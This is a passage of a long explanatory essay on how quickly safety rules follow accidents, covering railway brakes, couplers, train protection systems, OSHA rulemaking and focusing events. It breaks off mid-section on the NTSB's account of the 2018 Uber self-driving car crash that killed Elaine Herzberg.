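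Hutchinson could only advise. An Act of 1871 provided for formal inquiries into accidents, and the Board could require safety equipment on new lines before they opened. New lines had long been required to have the block system, but the Armagh line had opened in 1864, before that requirement existed. The inspectors could not make a company change the brakes on trains it was already running. According to Hansard, they had recommended automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents since 1877.

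This advice had some effect. By 1889 about 60 percent of rolling stock in England had brakes that complied. Another 22 percent had brakes that worked along the whole train but did not meet the conditions, and 18 percent had no whole-train brakes. In Scotland 40 percent had none. Of the four main Irish companies, only one had any automatic brakes, on one engine and six vehicles. Many companies evidently changed their brakes without a law, but this did not help passengers of the companies that were slowest to change.

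Three days after Hutchinson finished his report, the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, promised a Bill. The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August 1889, 79 days after the collision and exactly twelve years after the circular. Before the Act passed, an MP told Parliament about another runaway on the same railway, in which 34 vehicles, including two coaches carrying soldiers, rolled back for several miles. He said they had avoided hitting a mail train only because it was 40 minutes late. Hicks Beach replied that the facts were "not quite as stated" and saw no need for an inquiry.

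The Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board order a company to adopt the block system and to interlock its points and signals so that a signalman could not set them in conflict. The Board could also require passenger trains to have brakes that could work on every vehicle, that drivers and guards could both apply, that acted instantly, and that came on automatically if the connection failed. These were mostly performance requirements.

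Each company still needed its own order with its own deadline. A year after the Act, many of the main companies had not received one. The Board was still discussing how to treat "mixed" trains, which carried both goods and passengers, but according to Hansard, Hicks Beach said most companies were already preparing to comply. The order to the Great Northern gave it 18 months from 20 November 1890. At the end of 1890, the company had the block system on 14 percent of its double track and less than 9 percent of its single track. Hansard records that the Board let the company raise an extra £60,220 to pay for the work. If the company met its deadline, it finished almost three years after the collision.

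### Couplers in the United States

American railway workers died in much larger numbers than passengers, usually one at a time. In 1893 one in nine men who worked on trains was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). Coupling cars accounted for 44 percent of the casualties. With the usual "link and pin" coupler, a man had to stand between two cars as they came together, guide an iron link into a socket and drop a pin through it. People judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost, and makers of artificial limbs advertised directly to railway workers.

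Couplers that locked on contact would save workers from having to go between the cars, but a coupler is useful only if it fits the one on the next car, which might belong to another railroad. Several states passed conflicting safety laws in the 1880s. Railroads generally opposed regulation because of the cost, while the new labour unions campaigned for it. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

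The Safety Appliance Act became law on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898 it banned cars without automatic couplers from interstate traffic and required each train to have enough power brakes for the engine driver to control its speed. A railroad would pay $100 for each violation. If illegal equipment injured a worker, the railroad could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

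The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways, later postponed the deadline to 1 August 1900 at the railroads' request. McDonald's yearly figures cover trainmen hurt while coupling or uncoupling cars. The rates here divide the casualties by the number employed:

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
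| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 0.9 | 12.8 |

The best evidence that the Act worked is the 60 percent drop in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901, on either side of the deadline. The fall in 1894 came too early for the deadline to explain it, and railroads employed fewer trainmen that year, so they may have been running fewer trains. Deaths fell less than injuries after 1899, and couplers did not prevent most other kinds of railway deaths. In 1905, train accidents of all kinds still killed 3,588 railway employees, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 108-182*.

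Congress also had to fix the Act, because it was unclear whether it covered the many railroads that ran entirely within one state but exchanged cars with other railroads. A second Act in 1903 extended the rules to all vehicles on lines that carried interstate traffic. It also required power brakes on half the cars in each train and let the commission raise that share. The commission could therefore tighten the rule as more cars had brakes, without going back to Congress, and it raised the share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

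### Positive train control

Automatic brakes stop a train whose cars separate, but they do not help if the driver misses a red signal. American railways also had devices that braked automatically when a driver failed to respond to a signal, and in 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railroads to install them on a total of about 5,000 miles of track. In 1947 it required these devices, or signals displayed in the cab, wherever trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more. A railroad could avoid the expense by limiting its trains to 79 miles an hour.

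In 1969 two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress had set up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, investigated. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 because the department's own decisions might have contributed to an accident. The NTSB investigates rail, air and road accidents, including a later death involving a self-driving car, but like Hutchinson it can only recommend changes. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which writes the rail safety rules, can decline to make them. In 2019 the FRA had 89 open recommendations from the NTSB, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak*.

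In its first recommendation on the subject, made in 1970 after Darien, the NTSB asked the FRA to study whether it was feasible to require automatic train control where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* traces what happened next. In 1983 the FRA reviewed its signal rules and saw no compelling reason to change the 80-mile-an-hour threshold. In 1990 the NTSB put train control on its first list of "most wanted" improvements. In 1997, after a collision in Maryland killed eight passengers and three crew, the NTSB asked the FRA to require automatic separation of trains on every line that carried passengers. The FRA replied that the equipment was expensive and that requiring it might force passenger services to cut back, sending people to the roads, where they were less safe.

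The time from remedy to rule therefore depends on which recommendation is used as the starting point. The 2008 law came 38 years after the NTSB's 1970 recommendation, which asked only for a study, and 11 years after the 1997 recommendation.

By then the remedy had a name, positive train control (PTC), and a definition. A PTC system has to prevent trains from colliding with each other, derailing through excessive speed, entering track where people are working, or running through a switch left in the wrong position. It works roughly like this:

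1. Radio units beside the track report the signals and the positions of the switches. The control centre sends speed limits and tells the train how far it may go.
2. A computer on the locomotive compares this information with the train's speed and position and with a stored map of the track.
3. It works out how far the train needs to stop, which can be several miles for a heavy freight train.
4. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond in time, it applies the brakes.

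In 2003, Congress asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for an updated economic analysis. The FRA's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) estimated that an extensive version would cost $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion to install and prevent $40 million to $96 million in accident costs a year. Even with the lowest installation cost and the highest savings, preventing accidents would take more than 20 years to pay for the equipment, without counting interest or maintenance. FRA studies in 1994 and 1999 had reached the same conclusion.

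A consultant working for the FRA found much larger benefits elsewhere. If the same equipment helped railroads run trains more reliably, customers might save $1.55 billion to $2.5 billion a year, and freight moving from trucks to trains would prevent deaths on the roads. The railroads disputed many of his assumptions. Even if he was right, they had little reason to invest, because they would receive less than 6 percent of the total benefit and might lose money.

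### Thirty-four days, then twelve years

In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. Chlorine escaped from one of the cars, killing nine people, and 5,400 had to leave their homes. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2007 that would have required positive train control (PTC) in some circumstances. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the driver had been texting.

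The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October, 34 days after the Chatsworth collision. The collision probably secured the Act's passage, but Congress could move so quickly because a bill already existed. The Act required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services, and on busy freight lines that carried chemicals dangerous to inhale.

The railroads missed that deadline. In September 2015, GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported that 20 of the 29 railroads interviewed expected to finish one to five years late. The following month, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment but still had to test it.

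Some of the delay came because the technology wasn't ready. A PTC system has more than 20 major components, including radios, locomotive computers and a detailed track database. Some existed before the Act, but no one had designed them to work together, and many others had to be developed from scratch. A few suppliers served the whole industry, so smaller railroads struggled to get equipment and help. Commuter railroads also needed radio frequencies in crowded cities. Their trade association told METRO Magazine that the 2015 deadline had never been realistic. It had an obvious interest in more time, but GAO's 2013 report, also called *Positive Train Control*, had described the same problems. GAO also found that railroads worried about whether the FRA had enough staff to check and certify their systems.

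The hardest problem was getting the railroads' systems to work together. Congress had set a performance requirement and let each railroad choose its own system, but American trains often run on another company's track, so a locomotive's computer has to work with equipment that the other company installed. One large freight railroad had 260 tenants (companies that run trains on its track) and had to work out which of them needed PTC. Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2019) reports that by March 2019, railroads had completed only 38 of the 227 links between owners and tenants that required compatible systems.

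People continued to die on lines where the work was unfinished. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106, and eight passengers died. In December 2017 another Amtrak train derailed at DuPont, Washington, on the first day of service over an upgraded route. The operators had opened the route while PTC was still being installed, and three passengers died. Two months later an Amtrak train hit a parked freight train in South Carolina, killing two crew members. The freight railroad had switched off the signals there for work that included preparing for PTC.

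The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where it was required. Forty-one railroads had taken part, with about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans. The agency had estimated the total cost at about $14 billion.

The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated between 1969 and 2019 that PTC could have prevented. They killed almost 300 people. The count fairly reflects how long the danger lasted, but it exaggerates how many accidents a faster regulator could have stopped, because American railroads began developing radio-based train control only in 1983 and the first systems were too expensive to use nationwide. Older devices, such as automatic stops and signals in the cab, could still have prevented some of the accidents. The line at Chatsworth had neither, reportedly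 in part because of the cost of equipping the freight locomotives that shared it.

### Britain chooses a cheaper system

Britain faced the same decision at about the same time. On 12 December 1988, a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. The government appointed a barrister, Anthony Hidden, to investigate under the 1871 Act that had been in force at the time of Armagh. He submitted his report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), on 27 September 1989. Its recommendations included installing automatic train protection (ATP), broadly the British equivalent of PTC, once British Rail had finished testing it.

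ATP could not have prevented the Clapham accident, because the driver had not ignored a signal. The rail regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* acknowledges that a wiring error had caused the signal itself to fail. But a crash at Purley the following March, in which a driver did pass a red signal, added to the pressure for ATP.

British Rail tried automatic train protection (ATP) on two routes and found that it worked. In 1994 it estimated that fitting ATP to the whole network would cost about £759 million over 20 years (Hansard, 1996). The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, rejected the plan in March 1995. His reasons were that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3 percent of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that the safety regulator thought the same money could save more lives elsewhere (Hansard, 1995).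 He also mentioned a project to improve the existing warning system so that it would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

That project became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Unlike ATP, which supervises a train's speed continuously, TPWS checks trains only at certain places, such as the approach to a signal where a collision is likely. It brakes them if they are going too fast or pass the signal at red. Railways could add it to existing signals.

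In September 1997 an express train passed red signals at Southall, in west London, and hit a goods train, killing seven people. The express was part of the ATP trial and also had the standard warning system, but neither system was switched on, according to Railway Gazette. The crash pushed the operator to bring its ATP into full use, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*.

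*The Railway Safety Regulations 1999*, dated 30 July, made TPWS compulsory and gave railways until the end of 2003 to comply. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express, killing 31 people. The regulations came before the collision, although it is sometimes credited with prompting them. They could not have helped because railways did not yet have to comply. Railways installed TPWS across the network in 2002 and 2003, about four years after the regulations and fourteen after Hidden's report.

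TPWS seems to have worked. The rail industry had expected it to remove over 80 percent of the risk that ATP would (Hansard, 2002). Between the installation of TPWS and early 2012, no one in Britain was killed in an accident of the kind ATP prevents, according to *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013). Such accidents were already rare, so eight years without a fatal one might be partly luck.

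A public inquiry after Ladbroke Grove supported TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported in 2001 that the inquiry also called for full ATP by 2008 on all routes where trains exceeded 160 kilometres an hour. In 2009 about 4 percent of British track had ATP, compared with 90 percent in Germany and 99 percent in the Netherlands. Evans points out that the success of TPWS made the safety case for ATP even weaker, because fewer deaths were left for it to prevent.

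### Was the cost objection right?

Evans reports cost-benefit estimates for all three systems over 20 years:

| | British ATP | TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on preventing a death | £0.784 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13,205 million |
| Deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
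| Safety benefit per £1 or $1 spent | £0.12 | £0.18 | $0.05 |
| Installed nationwide? | No | Yes | Yes |

TPWS appears to cost more than ATP only because Evans used later prices for it and did not discount its future costs. He also thinks the estimate for ATP was too low.

None of the three comes close to paying for itself in safety alone. The value of a life at which each would break even can be calculated from Evans's figures as V × (C − D) ÷ B, where V is the official value of a life, C the cost, D the damage prevented and B the benefit from preventing deaths and injuries. For PTC, that is $6 million × (13,205 − 201) ÷ 473, or about $165 million per life. By comparison, NHTSA's reversing camera rule, which was itself unusually expensive, cost at most $26.3 million per life. The break-even value is about £14 million for British ATP and £11 million for TPWS.

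The money spent on PTC could probably have saved more people at level crossings, where roads cross the tracks. In the ten years to February 2016, 2,838 people died at American level crossings, compared with 75 railway passengers who died in accidents of any kind. But without the Act, the money might not have gone to crossings. Freight railroads paid for much of PTC themselves, and they might have spent their share on new track or paid it to shareholders instead.

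Supporters of train protection often argue that the railway should install any device that can prevent an accident. Passengers cannot protect themselves from a driver's mistake, and a minister who rejects the device will have to explain the next crash. Evans objects that this argument ignores cost, so it would justify almost any expense to remove almost any risk. It might still be reasonable to value railway passengers' lives above the official figure if the public does, but British researchers found that, even after Ladbroke Grove, people put about the same value on preventing a death on the railway as on the road.

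A better argument for PTC is that the FRA's estimates may have missed the worst accidents, because they were based on accidents that had already happened. Graniteville is a small town, and a similar chlorine leak in the middle of a large city could kill far more than nine people. Still, the FRA's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for PTC to pay for itself.

The FRA accepted that PTC failed the usual cost-benefit test and wrote that "Congress has in effect set its own value on PTC". Legislators are entitled to do that, but Ellig and Horney (2016), in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, complain that Congress was under no obligation to consider other solutions first. Cheaper ones were available. The FRA could have extended the 1947 rule to passenger trains running below 80 miles an hour, or Congress could have ordered something like TPWS for the most dangerous signals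 and curves. Either would probably have failed a strict cost-benefit test too, and American lines are much longer and carry far more freight than British ones. But railroads could have started with equipment that already worked and would not have needed twelve years to finish.

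## How long it took, and why some accidents led to rules quickly

A safety rule can look very quick or very slow, depending on where the count starts. Congress required positive train control (PTC) 34 days after the collision at Chatsworth, but 38 years after the NTSB first asked the FRA to study automatic train control. Here are the three times for eleven rules, starting with those that came soonest after the accident:

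| Rule | Accident credited | Accident to rule | Remedy to rule | Rule to installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), Britain, 1999 | Ladbroke Grove | Rule came 67 days before | 10 years | 4 years |
| PTC, US, 2008 | Chatsworth | 34 days | 38 years | 12 years |
| Automatic train brakes, UK, 1889 | Armagh | 79 days | 12 years | Almost 3 years on the Armagh line |
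| Hoverboard standard, US, 2016 | Fires in homes | A few months | Weeks | Unknown |
| Boiler rules, Massachusetts, 1907–08 | Grover factory | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | Unknown |
| Power grid standards, US, 2007 | 2003 blackout | 3 years 10 months | 9 years | Unknown |
| Tyre-pressure warnings, US, 2005 | Firestone tyre failures | 4 years 8 months from the recall | 4½ years | 2½ years |
| Reversing cameras, US, 2014 | Death of Cameron Gulbransen | 11 years 5 months | 6 years | 4 years |
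| Electrode leads, US, 1997 | Several deaths | Unknown | 2 years | 1 year for the first group |
| Airbags, US, 1991 | No single accident | – | 22 years | 6 years |
| Automatic couplers, US, 1893 | No single accident | – | Unknown | 7½ years |

For the car rules, installation refers to new cars only. Some of the starting dates for the remedy are debatable. For TPWS, the starting date is that of Anthony Hidden's 1989 report, although it recommended a more expensive system. For tyre-pressure warnings and reversing cameras, it is the date when Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule. NHTSA had considered a pressure warning in the 1970s, and counting from then would add more than twenty years. The hoverboard standard came from UL, which is not a public body.

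The Armagh collision happened on 12 June 1889, and the Act became law 79 days later, on 30 August. But the Board of Trade had set out the remedy in its circular on brakes exactly twelve years before that, on 30 August 1877. For PTC, the law followed the accident by 34 days, in September and October 2008. The whole process took 50 years, with 38 before the 2008 Act and another 12 for railroads to finish the work.

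TPWS, PTC and automatic brakes seem to be the fastest of the eleven, yet in each case experts had been recommending train protection or better brakes for at least ten years. They seem fast partly because preventable accidents were frequent. The NTSB counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that PTC could have prevented, about three a year. Whenever Congress acted, one of them would probably have happened in the previous few months, and people could have credited it with the law. Chatsworth was much deadlier than most of the 154 and probably did influence Congress. Still, a short gap between an accident and a law is weak evidence that legislators reacted quickly to the problem.

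### What the table leaves out

The table lists eleven rules that were adopted and omits accidents that led to none, so it cannot show how often an accident produces a rule or how long it typically takes for a remedy to be required. Some remedies have still not been required, and their delays could turn out to be the longest. For example, NHTSA proposed requiring brake overrides in April 2012 and, more than fourteen years later, has not issued a final rule.

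Choosing only successes also makes it hard to find out why they succeeded. Suppose a bill was already waiting before every law that passed quickly. That would explain very little if bills were also waiting before most accidents that legislators did not act on.

### How long regulators usually take

The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years.

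GAO counted from when OSHA publicly announced that it was working on a standard or first put it on its agenda, so the 93-month average excludes any years between an accident and that point. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal for the public to debate. The overall average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

This study also has a selection problem, though a smaller one, because it counts only finished standards. In 2012 OSHA was still working on standards for silica dust, begun in 1997, and beryllium, begun in 2000. Including them would have raised the average.

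The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed gave three main reasons for the delay: more procedural requirements since 1980, changes in OSHA's priorities, and courts that demand a lot of evidence. OSHA has to show that employers in each affected industry can meet a standard, technically and financially. To find out, its staff visit workplaces, but usually only where the employer agrees. If they want to survey an industry, they need at least a year to develop the survey and get the White House budget office to approve it.

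Deadlines seem to speed up standards. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 averaged about 100 months, calculated from GAO's totals. Deadlines alone may account for less than this 45-month difference, because Congress may have set them for the most urgent or least controversial standards, and in at least three cases it also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps. An agency can also miss its deadline, as NHTSA did with reversing cameras.

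OSHA took longer to issue safety standards (eight and a half years) than health standards (six years and four months), even though several experts thought health standards were harder to issue. GAO suggests that deadlines explain part of the gap, since 6 of the 23 health standards had them and only 3 of the 35 safety standards did. If a deadline saved 45 months on either kind, the difference in deadlines would account for about 8 months of the 26-month gap and leave the rest unexplained.

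OSHA is probably slow for a regulator, so its average is a poor guide to how long regulators take in general. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and that other federal agencies are faster still.

The 1970 Act that governs OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing voluntary standards without the usual hearings and comments, and it adopted a great many. By 2012 the vast majority of these were still unchanged, although the machinery they covered had changed. NHTSA also began by borrowing existing standards, and both agencies issued their first rules much faster than the ones they later had to work out for themselves.

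Committees that write voluntary standards avoid most of these legal steps, but their members still have to agree. ASME took about three and a half years to produce its boiler code, from September 1911 to the spring of 1915. At ISO, experts draft a standard, a committee comments on it, and national members vote before ISO publishes it. A committee can move quickly when the product is simple and the danger is obvious, as UL did when it wrote its hoverboard requirements within months.

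A regulator does not have to start writing a rule when an accident investigator recommends one. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent dust explosions in factories. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust explosions killed five more. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour law, that OSHA still had not issued a rule nearly six years after the recommendation. The railways may have a similar problem, since 89 NTSB recommendations were open at the FRA in 2019. That count leaves out the recommendations the FRA had already carried out, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of adoption.

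### What might make a rule come quickly

A rule is easier to write when a working remedy already exists. Automatic brakes were in use on much of the British network before Armagh, and boiler makers knew how to make butt joints. But working remedies also existed for years without a rule requiring them, so their availability doesn't determine the timing. A rule can also come before the remedy is ready. In 2008 Congress required positive train control (PTC) before anyone had built all the parts, and the missing technology delayed installation but not the law.

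A bill or draft written before an accident saves the time of writing and negotiating one afterwards. Members of Congress had introduced train control bills the year before Chatsworth. The Board of Trade had published its conditions for brakes twelve years before Armagh, so much of the technical work for the Act that followed was already done. But a bill can still take years to pass, and the one on reversing cameras took Congress about five.

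Accidents seem much more likely to lead to rules quickly when many people die together in public view. The collision at Armagh killed 78 people, the Grover explosion 58 and Chatsworth 25. Reversing vehicles killed about 210 people a year in the United States, usually one at a time, and the rule to prevent those deaths took more than eleven years. Airbags and couplers also addressed deaths that mostly happened one at a time, and no single accident forced a decision. But the British government turned down automatic train protection even after 35 people died at Clapham, and regulators acted within months on hoverboards, although the fires were scattered across people's homes.

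It is harder to say whether rules come faster when the cost falls on a few organised firms. A regulator has fewer firms to persuade and inspect, and ten companies together recalled half a million hoverboards. But large firms can also afford lawyers and lobbyists, and the small group of American carmakers held off airbags for two decades. Nearly all the rules in the table affected organised industries, so the table offers little basis for comparison. OSHA's experience suggests that spreading the cost over many industries does not speed up rulemaking, since the agency then has to study each industry.

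A regulator that already has the legal power can skip the legislature, but it doesn't always act quickly. NHTSA could have required reversing cameras at any time, and the FRA decided for years not to require train control. OSHA has taken nearly eight years on average to issue a standard, using powers it has had since 1970. Action on hoverboards was faster because the Consumer Product Safety Commission could treat them as defective without writing a rule, much as NHTSA does with recalls.

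None of the five conditions is enough by itself. The two laws that came soonest after an accident were those that followed Armagh and Chatsworth. Both cases met at least two of the conditions: many people had died at once, and people had already spent years working out proposals.

### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls accidents like these "focusing events". They are sudden and rare, harm a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. He took the idea from John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political climate come together. The accident draws attention to the problem, and people who already favour a solution then have a short time to promote it as a response. Their opponents try to delay the discussion until everyone has noticed the solution's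 cost.

Birkland's *After Disaster* tests this on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He compared the size of each event, such as the number of deaths or the value of the damage, with how much attention the subject received over the next two years. His 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* reports that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the discussion afterwards.

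An industry's willingness to testify to Congress depended on the accident. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and oil companies less often. The companies that did testify talked about oil spills in general. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the nuclear industry was keen to testify. The accident had done no visible damage, so the industry could argue that its back-up systems had worked.

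Birkland mostly measured how much attention events received, though, not whether they led to laws. How much an event focused attention can be judged only afterward, so his theory explains past accidents better than it predicts the effects of the next one. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls his original account incomplete at best. He had assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer and so narrows the choice of remedies, but he now thinks it can do the opposite.

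School shootings are one of his examples. After the 1999 killings at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for schools. Congress passed measures within its constitutional power, harsher penalties and funding for school security, which did not reflect the full range of explanations. He also argues that people overstate Three Mile Island's role in the decline of American nuclear power, which was well under way by 1974.

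This revised version fits the railway cases better than the original. After Armagh and Chatsworth, people who already had a proposal got a chance to pass it, though experts had learned little new about brakes or train control from either accident.

### The American drug law of 1938

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine with a poisonous solvent. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that nobody needed government approval to sell a new drug at the time. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law on 25 June 1938, within about nine months of the deaths.

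But according to FDA's *Part II*, the bill had already languished in Congress for five years. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) uses the Act to examine the idea, which they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The hearing records they drew on show that the Senate had already held hearings in December 1933, early 1934 and March 1935, and that the House had held more in the summer of 1935.

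The rule came about nine months after the accident, but the bill had taken five years. The deaths may also have changed the bill's contents. FDA's account of what it had been asking for mentions food standards, false claims for drugs, cosmetics, factory inspections and advertising, but not safety tests for new drugs.

Public anger was only part of the cause. Newspapers had largely ignored the bill, and few readers could have known what was in it. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's later book on the FDA gives much of the credit to the agency's own officials, who stepped into the crisis and set the agenda. The officials wanted more power, and they had the expertise to explain the deaths in a way that supported their case.

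The Act is good evidence that a disaster can get a stalled bill passed. But it is a single law, and it has the same selection problem as the table. Finding out how much the deaths mattered would also require looking at stalled bills that were not followed by a disaster, and at those that still failed after one.

### East Palestine

In February 2023 a defective wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train, derailing 38 cars in East Palestine, Ohio. Eleven of them carried hazardous materials. Days later, officials had the toxic chemicals in five tank cars released and burned, which sent a dark cloud over the town. Congress held numerous hearings and members introduced a rail safety bill, but it did not pass before the congressional term ended in January 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*.

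The bill came back as the Railway Safety Act, and in July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach it either to a large transportation bill or to a short extension of the existing law. NACo (2026), the association of American counties, puts the House version of the large bill at $580 billion over five years. A bill that size has to pass eventually, and smaller measures attached to it can pass with it. But the extension was likely to come first, and Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired one of the Senate committees involved, was leaning against adding rail safety to it, as Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) report in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*. A coalition of free-market groups also wrote to legislators to oppose the Act, according to Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*.

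The president signed an extension on 2 September, giving Congress more time to negotiate the large bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). On 21 November Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, said the Railway Safety Act was "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). The Act was still not law by then, three years and nine months after the derailment.

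East Palestine was sudden, harmful, public and tied to one place, so it meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It differed from Chatsworth in at least two ways that could explain the outcome. Nobody died in the derailment, and members of Congress introduced the rail safety bill only afterwards. By 2026 a bill was ready and both the administration and a leading Democrat supported it, but the derailment was no longer recent. If Congress does pass the Act after another accident, people may well credit that accident, and the time from accident to rule will look short.

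### Rules made in a hurry

Making rules quickly after an accident also has risks, because investigators may not yet know the cause and legislators have to rely on proposals that already exist. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed shortly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress did not set up a commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year later, and the commission reported in 2004. The Patriot Act was a criminal and intelligence law, not a technical standard, but a committee of engineers could make the same mistake. AECL made it with the Therac-25, when it redesigned a switch without knowing whether the switch had failed.

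A rule can also fit the last accident too closely, because the people who write it know exactly how that accident happened and design the test around it. The next accident may happen differently, and the remedy may bring dangers that the test does not measure. This can happen even when a rule is slow to arrive. Airbags took decades to become compulsory, and the test still did not cover the danger to children.

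Armagh shows that a quick law can be sound. Hutchinson finished his report in 26 days, but the cause was clear and railways already had years of experience with the brake. In 2008 Congress also knew what it wanted train control to do, but the equipment was not ready, and the industry could not meet the deadline Congress set. Haste harmed the timetable more than the choice of remedy, although Congress might have looked harder at cheaper systems if it had taken longer.

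Courts can undo a hurried rule. The quickest of OSHA's 58 standards, an update of the limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, took 15 months, but a court later threw out the entire update.

A temporary rule can protect people while the regulator works out a permanent one. OSHA can issue such emergency standards, but it has to show that workers face a grave danger, and the evidence is difficult to gather. It issued none between 1983 and GAO's study in 2012. During that period it often relied instead on its general power to penalise employers who ignore recognised hazards. In 2009, for instance, it cited a large retailer after a crowd of holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death, although no standard on crowds existed.

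## Self-driving cars: AI failures inside an established safety system

Self-driving cars entered an industry that already had accident investigators at the NTSB and a regulator, NHTSA, that could order recalls. When one of these cars first killed a pedestrian, both agencies could act without a new law.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car travelling at 39 miles an hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

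The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its class and past positions. But whenever the class changed, the system discarded the past positions. It also assumed anything classed as "other" was standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
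|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

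The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each new label erased the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

The car was about 350 feet away when it first detected her. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour needs about 135 feet to stop. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had started braking a little more than two seconds before impact.

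When the system did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The operator got no warning until the delay was over, 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

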